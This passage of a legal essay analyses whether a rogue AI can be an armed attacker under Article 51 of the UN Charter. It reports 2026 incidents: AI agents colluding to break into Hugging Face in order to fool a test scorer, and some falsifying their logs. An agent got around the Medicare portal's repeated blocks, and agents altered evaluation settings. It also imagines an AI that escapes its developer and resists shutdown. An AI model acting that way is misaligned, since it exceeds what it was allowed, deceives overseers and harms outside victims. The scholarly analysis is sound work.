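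Buchan first argues against requiring hostile intent. Supporters of the requirement argue that the Charter's ban grew out of the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war as an instrument of policy, and that nobody wages such a war by accident. Buchan replies that the Charter bans force, which is a broader category than war. Supporters also compare force with unlawful intervention, which requires coercion, and with threats of force, which require intention. Buchan answers that these are separate prohibitions with their own content.

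The dispute over state practice centres on the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. American forces, relying on an outdated map, hit the embassy and killed several Chinese nationals. China protested that the United States had violated diplomatic law and China's sovereignty, but did not expressly cite Article 2(4). Those who think a breach of that article requires hostile intent take the omission as a sign that China saw no breach. Buchan points out that China called the bombing a blatant transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter.

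This evidence is weak support for either view. Buchan admits that China's position would also fit a rule of general intent or one of negligence. The crew did mean to bomb a building, after all. States' responses were just as mixed after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Iran argued that the act would have been just as unlawful if it were a mistake, but it also accused the crew of gross negligence. Several other states seemed to accept that an honest mistake about being under attack could matter legally.

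Recent statements on cyber operations give Buchan more support. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", which implies that intention is not essential, and the African Union uses similar language. Buchan finds no published national position that requires intention or negligence. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a similar shift towards effects, causation and foreseeability, and suggests that AI reinforces this shift because opaque systems make it hard to establish anyone's state of mind.

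If intention is not required, there must be a causation test so that states are not responsible for every remote consequence of their acts. Buchan applies a two-stage test only after an act has been attributed to a state, to determine which effects the act caused.

The first stage is to establish factual causation, which means showing that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct. If a state sends a surveillance drone over its neighbour and the drone crashes into a village, the state is a factual cause of the harm. The test works badly when several causes would each have been enough. If several states separately attack the same military network, and any one of the attacks would have disabled it, none of the attacks counts as a factual cause. Buchan notes that some scholars prefer a more complicated test for this reason, but that international courts have hardly used it.

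The second stage is legal, and limits responsibility to what is fair. Norway asks whether the harm was direct, a test Buchan thinks leaves out too many knock-on effects. The United States asks whether it was proximate, a term he finds vague. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected forcible effects in the ordinary course of events. This differs from negligence because a state that took every sensible precaution is still responsible if the harm was foreseeable despite those precautions.

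| What happens after a state deploys the system | Does the state breach Article 2(4), on Buchan's view? |
| --- | --- |
| A surveillance drone crashes abroad in a storm that forecasters had predicted | Yes |
| The same drone crashes in a freak storm | No |
| A hacker corrupts the system's training data despite rigorous safeguards | No |
| An enemy fools the system with a trick that has worked on it before | Yes |
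| Covert code in a nuclear plant's isolated network escapes when a technician accidentally releases it | Yes, even if the state took reasonable steps to contain it |
| Spying software learns to delete data or shut down networks, which nobody designed it to do | Yes, unless the state was reasonably confident that it would not |

Russia would have caused NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine under these tests, assuming its officers released the code. The damage would not have happened without the release, and any reasonable state would expect a self-spreading program to leave the country through the networks of international companies. The same approach could apply to armed attacks. Buchan notes that the Tallinn Manual counts all reasonably foreseeable effects of a cyber operation when assessing whether it was an armed attack.

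The drone examples reveal a weakness in the theory. Buchan writes that armed force requires a weapon, but a surveillance drone is not obviously one. If its crash is a use of force because people died, then the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 seems to be one too. A state ran that reactor, and its fallout crossed many borders, yet governments treated the disaster as an accident. Intention may therefore still matter at an earlier stage, in deciding whether something was force at all.

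His last example, the spying software, comes closest to a rogue AI. Buchan believed that the technology had not reached this stage, though AI agents have since broken into outside computer systems that nobody told them to attack. He argues that states should not deploy a system unless they are reasonably confident about how it will behave, and that a state that deploys one without that confidence should be responsible for the results. This means that the more carefully a state has tested its system, the less likely it is to be responsible when the system goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw. The victim of such a failure might then have no right of self-defence on the state-only reading, even if the failure killed people.

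### From weapon to attacker

If Johnston is right, a victim state does not have to prove what a rogue AI wanted, or whether it wanted anything, which removes one obstacle to treating the AI as an armed attacker. But Johnston describes AI as a means of making decisions to use force, or of supplying reasons for decisions that humans make. Buchan writes about systems that states deploy, and he expressly leaves aside whether the ban on force binds non-state actors. In both articles someone is behind the act, and only that actor's state of mind is irrelevant. Their reasoning cannot be applied to an act with no one behind it.

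A weapon does not become an attacker just because nobody controls it any more. Once the mine that hit the *Bridgeton* was in the water, nobody could steer it or choose its target. The judges asked who had laid it and against whom, and did not consider whether the mine itself was the attacker. NotPetya spread from machine to machine without anyone directing it, and governments still blamed the people who released it.

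The same holds for a far more capable machine. In *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, Albader (2023) imagines a government deploying an autonomous weapon that unexpectedly begins attacking everyone, including civilians. *Force majeure* precludes the wrongfulness of a state's act when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control prevents it from meeting its obligations. A state cannot rely on it if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk, and a government that launches an unpredictable weapon has arguably done both. Even if the excuse succeeded, the attack would still be the state's act rather than the machine's.

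International law has no test for when a machine would become an armed attacker. Lewis, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the law essentially presupposes human agents. Buchan's treatment of intervening causes supports this view. When a human hacker unforeseeably takes over a drone, he counts the hacker as a new and independent cause, and the deploying state is no longer responsible. When software develops an ability to attack, he asks only whether the state should have expected it. The software may break the chain of causation, as an unforeseeable storm does, but he does not discuss whether it could be the attacker, as the hacker is.

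Whether a released system counts as a state's weapon therefore depends on how it got loose. If a state launched it as an operation and then lost control, it is still that state's weapon, at least while the harm is of a kind the state should have expected. The victim can then name that state as the attacker on any reading of Article 51. If the system spends years rewriting itself and moving between countries, its connection to the state might become too weak to support that claim, and the victim would have to look for another attacker.

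If a private company built the system and lost control of it, there may be no state conduct. The harm would not have happened without the company, but causing harm is not the same as attacking. If intention is irrelevant and private bodies can commit armed attacks, a company that carelessly lets a dangerous system escape could count as an armed attacker, which few governments would accept. The group reading avoids this result because it requires an organised group that uses violence, and a careless software company is not one.

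The event reading has the opposite difficulty, because it needs some way to exclude accidents. A forgotten mine from an old war that drifts into a ferry may kill as many people as a bomb, but it would be strange to call the sinking an armed attack by the mine. A rogue AI that looks for weak points in a power grid, and tries another route when engineers block the first, is less like that mine. Its actions are directed towards causing damage, as a missile's guidance is directed towards a target, but no one outside the system has chosen the target. A supporter of the event reading could treat this direction towards damage as enough to separate an attack from a disaster. That would bring back something close to intention, but engineers could look for it in the system's behaviour without deciding whether the system has a mind.

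## The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. Their victims included an American technology company, the owner of a German website and an Australian government agency. These break-ins are the nearest real events to an attack by a rogue AI, although none came close to an armed attack and a known company was running the agents each time. The Australian case also shows how a government reacted when one of its own agencies was the victim.

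### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended to isolate the agents from one another. Some of the exercises turned out to be impossible. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages for one another, and began to work together. On 11 July they started attacking Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models.

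The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack was not part of the exercises OpenAI had set, and agents joined it despite recognising this.

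The numbers are approximate. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. But METR had the messages and reasoning of the agents under investigation, which are far better evidence of motive than a victim state would normally have.

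A victim state that has to prove a continuing attack might not be able to trust the operator's logs, which would otherwise be the obvious evidence. The agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale.

It is not entirely clear how well OpenAI could have stopped the attack. The agents were running in its own test, and their message board was inside software that the company operated. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and activity on the board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. METR did not learn why so many runs ended at once and did not examine OpenAI's response. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI disclosed another incident, on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on its research computers and changed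 the settings of an evaluation. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not lost the power to end a run, but an agent that can alter its operator's machines might eventually be able to interfere with that power.

### The German website and the Anthropic tests

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The legal scholar Tsvetelina van Benthem quotes the report in *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The website's owner lost control of a page, which is a nuisance and perhaps a crime, but probably too minor to concern the Security Council.

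Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to EJIL: Talk!, the company had already acknowledged break-ins at three companies by the time of the fourth disclosure. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

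In the Anthropic cases, unlike the others, people did ask the AI agents to hack, but not to hack real targets. These cases resemble a military exercise in which someone has loaded live shells by mistake. A gunner who ignores signs that the shells are real is partly to blame, but complaints should obviously go to the army that organised the exercise.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs an online statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach of that portal to reporters in New York on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said that on 18 June, OpenAI's research team used an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it found a way around the blocks, reached non-public files and wrote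 files to an internal server.

OpenAI notified the agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia took another five days to report the email to the government's cyber security centre, and Albanese learned of the breach the following weekend. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries inside the government.

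Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. He also said that the system had not "in any way" been compromised. That claim is hard to reconcile with the files the agent wrote to the server, though Albanese agreed that there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network.

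| Incident | Who was harmed | Operator | Did anyone order it? | Could the operator stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German website, spring | The site's owner | OpenAI | No order has come to light | Unclear |
| Medicare portal, June | A government agency | OpenAI | Researchers ordered a search, not a break-in | Probably, once it noticed |
| Hugging Face, July | A private company | OpenAI | No, the agents went beyond their exercises | Probably, though METR did not examine this |
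| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July to September | At least three companies | Anthropic | Testers asked for simulated attacks, not real ones | Probably, once it noticed |

### How far these incidents were from an armed attack

*Nicaragua*'s comparison with regular troops can be adapted to the Medicare breach by asking what Australia would have called it if a foreign intelligence service had read the same files. Australia would have called it spying, which states do to one another constantly and do not treat as a use of force, let alone an armed attack. Nobody died in any of the four cases, and no power station or hospital stopped working. Even states with a low threshold for an armed attack have described something much worse, such as Singapore's example of a long outage of critical infrastructure.

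Even added together, the incidents would not amount to an armed attack. The Tallinn Manual would combine small related attacks by one originator, but a series of intrusions that did no physical damage is still not grave enough to qualify.

The Hugging Face case also lacks a victim state. Article 51 protects members of the United Nations, and both the company that ran the agents and the company they attacked are headquartered in the United States. A private company can be a victim of an armed attack on its country, as the businesses with offices in the World Trade Center were in 2001, but the attack has to be grave enough for the country to treat it as an injury to itself.

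An AI system is rogue if it acts without orders and its developer cannot stop it. The agents did act without orders, but nobody has shown in any of the four cases that the developer couldn't stop them. The cases do show that the power to stop an agent is of little use to a victim if the operator doesn't know that anything is wrong. OpenAI either failed to notice the Medicare breach for weeks, or noticed it and waited to tell anyone. The delay made little difference in a slow theft of statistics, but a delay of even a few hours could be disastrous in an attack on a power grid.

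METR's findings also bear on whether software could be organised enough to count as an armed group. One agent coordinated others and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received tasks that traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for taking charge of a task, vetoing a plan or calling a halt, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. International criminal tribunals look for similar features, including a command structure, the capacity to plan joint operations, supplies and discipline, when they decide whether a group is organised enough to be a party to an armed conflict. Their test is part of the laws of war rather than Article 51, but it is probably the closest guide lawyers have.

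The agents did better on that test than one might expect, given that each was supposed to be working alone. But their organisation lasted only days and depended on computers that OpenAI supplied. Al-Qaeda survived the loss of its camps in Afghanistan, whereas there is no evidence that these agents could have kept operating after OpenAI's test ended. Supporters of the group reading who still want to exclude AI systems would do better to argue that a group must consist of people than that software cannot organise itself.

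### What governments said and did

Australia's first response to the Medicare breach was a telephone call. Albanese spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to express "extreme concern" about the incident and disappointment at the delay. He then announced a taskforce and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. According to Xinhua, the taskforce would also consider whether existing laws were fit for purpose. The government's own name for the event, in the title of PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review, is an "AI-driven cyber incident". (PM&C is the prime minister's department.)

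OpenAI apologised within days and promised its own Australian task force to prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In November, Albanese released the findings of the government's review and announced an AI safety regulator (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026). The government also planned "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

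The language had been similar in July, when the victim was Hugging Face. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which gathers electronic intelligence and belongs to the defence portfolio, published a notice for businesses and government bodies. The directorate is probably the Australian agency most likely to use military vocabulary, but it described the event as testing by OpenAI that demonstrated advanced hacking techniques, and it wrote of opportunities and emerging risks.

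The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore also examined how domestic criminal and privacy laws might apply when an AI system gains unauthorised access to data. Criminal law is hard to apply here because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access or knew that they had no permission, and OpenAI's researchers had asked only for spending figures.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A civil suit avoids some of the difficulty about intention, because a company can be liable for carelessness. But existing law may not be enough. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds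 that gaps remain, especially for the companies that develop the models.

Albanese had warned that summer that Australia could not outsource its sovereignty to foreign technology companies. An expert recalled the warning in comments that Scimex, a science news service, published after the Hugging Face attack. Albanese was talking about economic and political dependence, not hacking, and a country can become too dependent without anyone breaking international law.

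No government appears to have described any of these incidents as a use of force or an armed attack, or to have claimed a right of self-defence.

### Sovereignty without intention

The legal concept of sovereignty is more promising for intrusions that do little damage. Van Benthem's post starts from the Tallinn Manual, under which one state can violate another's sovereignty either by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping functions that belong to government. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had belonged to a foreign state, Australia could have tried the first argument because the agent wrote files to a government server, and the second because that server supports a public health scheme. The second argument looks weaker, because the portal apparently kept publishing statistics.

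Either argument would have raised an old legal dispute. Britain denies that international law contains a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, and states that accept the rule disagree about whether unauthorised access is enough to break it. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the dispute as a trade-off. A strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts what its own hackers may do abroad. Van Benthem sets the dispute aside and assumes that the obligation exists.

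The obligation to respect sovereignty binds states, and OpenAI is not a state. Van Benthem notes that the incidents so far have involved only companies, or companies and governments. She then imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend itself against outside threats. The model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She asks whether breaching the obligation requires intent, which would be missing here.

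There is a good case that intent is unnecessary. Under the International Law Commission's general approach, a state can be responsible for a wrongful act it did not intend, unless the particular obligation requires intent. A military aircraft that crosses a border because of a faulty compass has still entered foreign airspace without permission. But as International Law Blog points out, states accused of wrongdoing have often pleaded misunderstanding or operational error, which suggests that they expect a mistake to matter, though they may expect it only to soften the reaction.

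A violation of sovereignty would not have allowed Australia to use force, even if a state had been behind it. The usual remedies are a protest, a demand for reparation, and countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful and are meant to press the responsible state to comply. Australia might have had a different complaint against the United States, where OpenAI works, for poor supervision. An article in Just Security argues that states arguably have to exercise care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. Such a complaint would not make the actions of OpenAI's agents acts of the United States.

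Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser when the Obama administration was defending drone strikes on al-Qaeda as self-defence. For incidents like those of 2026, regulation has an advantage over Article 51, which doesn't help until the harm is extreme.

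### What the reactions prove about the law

The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying customary international law list official public statements as evidence that states accept a practice as law, so Albanese's press conference could count. OpenAI's apology could not be used this way, because the conduct of private companies is not state practice. The writings of van Benthem and of Koh and Walton do not create law either, though a court may use scholars' work to help determine what the law is.

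However, a statement is useful evidence only if the speaker is taking a position on what international law allows or requires. Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", but a government might say that about lawful conduct too. His request for advice about offences concerned Australian law.

Australia had a simple reason not to invoke Article 51 over the health statistics, since the harm was far too small on every reading of the article. The silence about self-defence is not evidence that states do not regard AI systems as possible attackers. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected a similar inference in the *Lotus* case of 1927. France argued that states had no right to prosecute foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas because they had seldom done so. The Court replied that such restraint would be evidence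 of custom only if states had felt a duty to abstain.

Describing the break-ins as a matter of crime and regulation does not rule out self-defence either. Security Council Resolution 1373 covered both criminal law and self-defence in 2001, and the United States bombed al-Qaeda and also prosecuted its members. A government that calls an AI break-in a crime has therefore not committed itself to treating a far worse one only as a crime.

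Article 51 is part of a treaty, and under the usual rules of interpretation, later practice carries most weight when it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. A few statements by one government about one minor breach do not show such agreement. A government that wrote to the Security Council claiming self-defence against an AI system would have to identify the attacker and defend its legal claim, so its letter would be much better evidence, especially if other governments answered it.

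The reactions are more informative about necessity. Albanese could telephone the head of the company responsible, and the company could change how it ran its models. Force is unnecessary while such a call is enough. Australia showed restraint even though it was one of the nine states that claimed a broad right to use force against non-state actors at the 2021 Security Council meeting. Its statements about the Medicare breach neither withdrew that claim nor extended it to software.

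## A worked example of an AI attacker with no operator

The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 all had an operator whom others could contact, and none did enough harm to count as an armed attack. This section therefore uses a hypothetical case to show what the readings of Article 51 imply.

### The invented case

A private company in State C develops an AI system that finds flaws in industrial software. The system copies itself out of the company's computers, and the company tries to shut it down and fails. Nobody else directs it. The system rents servers from an ordinary hosting firm in State B with money it has made online. State B's government does not know the system exists. In midwinter, the system uses those servers to disable State A's power grid. Hospitals and homes lose electricity, and 300 people die. Copies of the system keep probing the substations that engineers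 have repaired, and State A expects more attacks within days.

Suppose for now that State A can prove all this. The harm is then very probably grave enough to count as an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam report that Norway thinks an operation that severely damages or disables a state's critical infrastructure may qualify. The African Union's members distinguish scale, which includes how long an attack lasts and what it hits, from effects, meaning the extent of the damage. A national blackout with hundreds of deaths is serious in both scale and effects. The code killed these people indirectly, through cold and failed ventilators. Australia counts indirect consequences that one could reasonably expect when it assesses whether a cyber operation is a use of force, and deaths are to be expected when a country loses power in winter.

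Timing is not a great obstacle either. The African Union's members doubt that a state may use force before an attack has happened, citing the words "if an armed attack occurs", but State A has already suffered one blackout, and further attacks by the same system would continue that attack. Even if each attack counted as new, State A could rely on Australia's position, which allows a state to act at its last opportunity for effective defence once the attacker is clearly committed to attacking. "Committed" is an odd word for software, but copies that are still testing the substations are good evidence that more attacks are coming.

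The remaining question is whether anyone or anything in this example can be an armed attacker, which is separate from whether State A may use force in State B.

### Four readings applied

Under the state-only reading, State A has no right of self-defence. State B's government did not send, direct or help the system. State C's government may have supervised the company badly, but that would at most breach some other duty. Even the loosest version of this reading, under which tolerating an armed group is enough, requires the government to know what it is tolerating. France, Brazil and the African Union's members have all taken the state-only view of cyber attacks. France made an exception for Islamic State as a "quasi-State", but a program on rented servers governs no territory. If the blackout had hit Brazil, its own published position would count against a claim of self-defence.

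On the group reading, the argument is about the system itself. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and Britain accept that non-state actors can commit armed attacks through cyberspace. The American wording is broad enough to cover any attacker that is not a state, so State A's lawyers could argue that it covers a rogue AI. But these governments were presumably thinking of people. Germany, for example, explained its view by referring to operations against al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

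State A would therefore have to show that the copies form an organised armed group, so the result depends on how the software works. A thousand copies that divide up the work look something like a group, while one large program does not, even if it does the same damage. State A's engineers may be unable to tell which they are facing.

On the event reading, State A has suffered an armed attack because the force that struck it was grave enough. However, Tsagourias discusses only two kinds of attacker, states and non-state actors, and it is not clear that he would count a machine as either.

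A fourth reading treats the AI as a weapon and whoever released it as the attacker. This needs no new kind of attacker, and Buchan accepts that an AI-enabled weapon can be a means of armed force like any other. The reading works well for weapons that select their own targets, because someone still launches them. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets, and added: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

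Nobody launched the system in the invented case. The company lost control of it, and it is a stretch to call that a release. Even if the company is treated as the attacker, force against it would achieve nothing and so fail the test of necessity. The company has already tried to stop the system, and bombing its offices in State C would not keep the power on in State A. State A could reply that self-defence lets it destroy the weapon itself, as an air force may shoot down a missile without attacking the country that fired it. But this weapon is in State B, and the carelessness of a company in State C does not justify using force in State B.

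If somebody had released the system on purpose, the weapon reading would be more useful, but State A would still have to show that whoever was responsible is a kind of attacker that Article 51 covers. A state would qualify on any reading. A militia would qualify on the group reading, but a lone saboteur would probably need the event reading.

Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, makes a similar distinction for an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A state might use one to wage war for global domination, or the system might go to war on its own behalf. Draper adds that the first situation can turn into the second, as would happen if a state lost control of its weapon. The distinction identifies who is behind a war but does not settle whether Article 51 covers a war that a machine directs.

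| Reading | Who is the attacker? | Has State A suffered an armed attack? | What could change the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-only | Nobody | No | Proof that a state sent the system, controlled it or was substantially involved |
| Group | The AI, if its copies can be an organised armed group | Probably not | Agreement that a group need not consist of people |
| Event | The AI | Yes | Evidence that the blackout was an accident |
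| Weapon | Whoever released the AI, and nobody did so on purpose | No, unless losing control of a system counts as attacking | Proof of a deliberate release |

### Legal personality, organisation and purpose

Opponents of State A could argue that software is not the kind of thing that can be an attacker. They might start by pointing out that an AI system has no legal personality in international law, meaning it cannot hold rights or duties under that law. Future of Citizenship's October 2026 blog post *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* discusses how international law treats the use of force to stop a rogue AI.

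Like al-Qaeda, an AI system is not a party to the UN Charter. Tsagourias notes that non-state actors in general are not recognised subjects of international law. Armed groups have a little legal personality because they owe some duties under the laws of war, but the United States and Britain did not rely on those duties when they claimed self-defence in 2001. A lack of legal personality is therefore a poor reason to exclude an AI system, unless one also excludes armed groups.

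Legal personality in domestic law would make little difference to whether an AI counts as an armed attacker. *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability for AI agents, proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation" that AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Ordinary companies can do all of that, and nobody thinks it makes them more likely to count as armed attackers. The proposal might still help a victim by tying an AI's actions to a human owner, whom the victim could ask to intervene. But a system that has escaped from its developer may never register as a corporation.

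Organisation is harder to dismiss, because the group reading requires it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, the 2017 edition of the study on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that the right of self-defence covers cyber operations by non-state actors. It acknowledges that lawyers are uncertain how organised a group must be, or whether it must be organised at all. The experts who accepted that a group with no state behind it can commit an armed attack disagreed about whether a lone individual can.

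A single AI program may be more like a lone individual than a group, and State A would then lose the support of some experts who take the wider view. These experts probably hesitate over individuals because they see one person, however destructive, as a matter for the police. That is partly true of the escaped system as well, since police in State B could enter a server hall and unplug a machine, even though they could not arrest a program.

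It is also hard to decide what belongs to the supposed group. *How to Count AIs* uses the term "thick identification" for sorting millions of AI entities into separate, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. This is fairly simple with a militia, since each fighter has one body. But the escaped system can copy itself or rewrite half its copies overnight. Suppose the company in State C had also sold the same model to hospitals, which use it to schedule surgery. Those copies run on identical code, but they have attacked nobody, and State A could hardly treat them as members of an armed group. Membership would have to depend on what each copy does and which others it works with.

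How much this matters depends on why organisation is legally relevant. If it is a sign that a group can carry out serious and sustained violence, the blackout is better evidence of that than the system's structure. But organisation may instead be relevant because people in an organised group answer to one another and can agree to stop fighting. In that case, the copies might not qualify, even if they assign tasks and follow instructions as OpenAI's agents did. Governments have not had to choose between these explanations, because human armed groups usually fit both.

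Purpose seems the least important of these features. The system might have cut the power to stop engineers from tracing its copies, with the deaths as a side effect, and an armed attack probably does not require an intention to harm the victim. Gill and Tibori-Szabó, quoted by Schmitt and Pakkam, offer a test for cyber acts that do no immediate physical harm. It covers an act that "has the effect of or is clearly aimed at" preventing a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, so the effect is enough without the purpose. But the test still requires organisation, because the act must be attributable to a state or an organised armed group, as well as hard to reverse.

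The system's purpose is still useful as evidence of whether it will attack again, because a system with no further reason to disable State A's grid would be less likely to do so.

### Why a flood is not an armed attack

The event reading avoids these puzzles but faces an objection. If it makes no difference who or what causes an armed attack, a flood that drowns 300 people and blacks out a country should count as one, and nobody thinks it does.

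Supporters could reply that their own wording excludes rivers. The International Law Association described self-defence as a response to an act, and rivers do not act. Tsagourias calls an armed attack a fact "irrespective of its perpetrator", which still implies that there is a perpetrator. This reply is fair but incomplete, because it does not explain why a computer program acts and a river does not.

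A better reply is that *armed* force requires a weapon, as Buchan writes. A river has no weapon, but the escaped system finds or writes code that will shut down a substation and then uses it as one.

Almost anything can be a weapon. If State B's army opened a dam to drown a town in State A, the water would be its weapon, and State A would have suffered an armed attack. The water differs from that in a natural flood only because someone has used it to do harm. The word *armed* therefore excludes a natural flood only by requiring that someone use the weapon. The French text of Article 51, which has the same authority as the English, also suggests this requirement, because it uses the phrase *agression armée* and it is hard to imagine an aggression without an aggressor.

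Supporters of the event reading therefore need to show that an AI system can be a user, and the natural argument is that it pursues goals. Buchan cites a European Commission expert group's definition of AI systems as systems that analyse their environment and take actions, with some autonomy, "to achieve specific goals". The escaped system's next move depends on which action is most likely to bring down the grid, whereas the route floodwater takes round a sandbag depends on the slope of the ground.

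The pursuit of goals would be too broad a test by itself. Locusts cross borders in search of food and can cause famine, yet no government has invoked Article 51 against them. Locusts do not use weapons, however, so the two replies work better as a single test, which requires that something selects a means of harm and uses it towards an end. A flood does neither, and a forgotten mine is a weapon but selects nothing. The escaped system meets the test because it does both.

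This answer is reasonable, but it makes it relevant who or what carried out the attack, so a supporter can no longer say that an armed attack is a fact whatever causes it. A critic might also suspect that someone designed the test to fit this one case. The best reply is that the test matches the purpose of self-defence. If states use self-defence to stop attacks and not to punish them, it matters whether the attacker will go on attacking, regardless of whether anybody can blame it.

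Force can sometimes stop a flood too, and air forces have bombed ice jams to save towns along a river. But if the jam lay across a border, the town's government would ask its neighbour for permission or plead a state of necessity, the excuse that the Court considered and rejected in the Wall opinion. It would not claim self-defence. Opponents of the event reading can argue that a rogue AI is like the ice jam, a danger that nobody is responsible for. They have some support from Roberto Ago, who, as Tsagourias notes, placed even the use of force against non-state actors under necessity. State A could then still plead necessity, but it would be asking others to excuse a breach instead of exercising its right of self-defence.

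### Proving that nobody is in control

So far this example has assumed that State A can prove everything. In practice it would have to persuade other governments that software on foreign machines had attacked it and that nobody was directing the software. Some of those governments would suspect that the claim was a pretext.

Brazil has cited the risk of abuse as a reason to limit self-defence to attacks by states. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, it warned that abuses of the right might be impossible to verify because cyber operations are hard to attribute, and it feared persistent, low-level military action by individual states. Calling an AI system *rogue* could make such abuse easier. Suppose State B's largest data centre trains models that compete with those of its rival, State A. To connect an attack to State B's government, State A needs evidence of orders, control or serious help.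 But if it only has to show that a program in the data centre has gone rogue, evidence of hostile traffic from the building may seem enough, even though hackers routinely send their traffic through other people's machines.

A state that had launched the system itself could also abuse the label by announcing that the system had escaped. On the state-only reading, State A would then have no right of self-defence unless it could prove that government's involvement. On the event reading, State A could still defend itself against the system, though not against the government that had launched it. The state-only reading therefore makes a false denial more tempting. Brazil's argument addresses only false accusations, which are more tempting on the event reading.

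The burden of proof is on State A. On the state-only reading, it must prove that a state was behind the system. On the event reading, it need not prove that no one controlled the system to show that an armed attack occurred, because the absence of a controller is not part of the definition. But force is unnecessary if an operator somewhere can switch the system off, so State A must look for an operator as part of proving necessity.

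No government can prove that nobody controls a program, so other states could fairly demand at most a serious search. State A could show that the company in State C had tried to shut the system down, that investigators had traced the payments for the servers without finding a person behind them, and that the copies were receiving no outside commands.

All of this evidence could be misleading. The company has an interest in exaggerating how completely it lost control. An operator might have given orders months earlier and none since. The system's own logs might be false, as some logs from OpenAI's agents were. Buchan adds that developers often cannot fully explain why an AI system behaved as it did. Secretly ordered behaviour may therefore look much the same from outside as unplanned behaviour.

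Some of the best evidence would be in State C, in the company's records of how it trained the system and lost control of it. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines damaged British warships in Albanian waters. It held that a victim may rely more freely on inference when another state's control of its territory keeps the victim from getting direct proof, but that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof. By the same reasoning, other governments could draw inferences if State C refused to open the company's records, but they could not treat the refusal as proof that State C was the attacker.

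State A expects another attack within days, and it might have none of the access that OpenAI gave METR's investigators. It would probably have to act on incomplete evidence and defend its decision afterwards.

### How the law could change

Only states can settle whether Article 51 covers an attacker like this one because, as Schmitt and Pakkam stress, only states can make international law and interpret it with binding authority. Until they agree, each state has some latitude to interpret the Charter for itself, as long as it does so in good faith.

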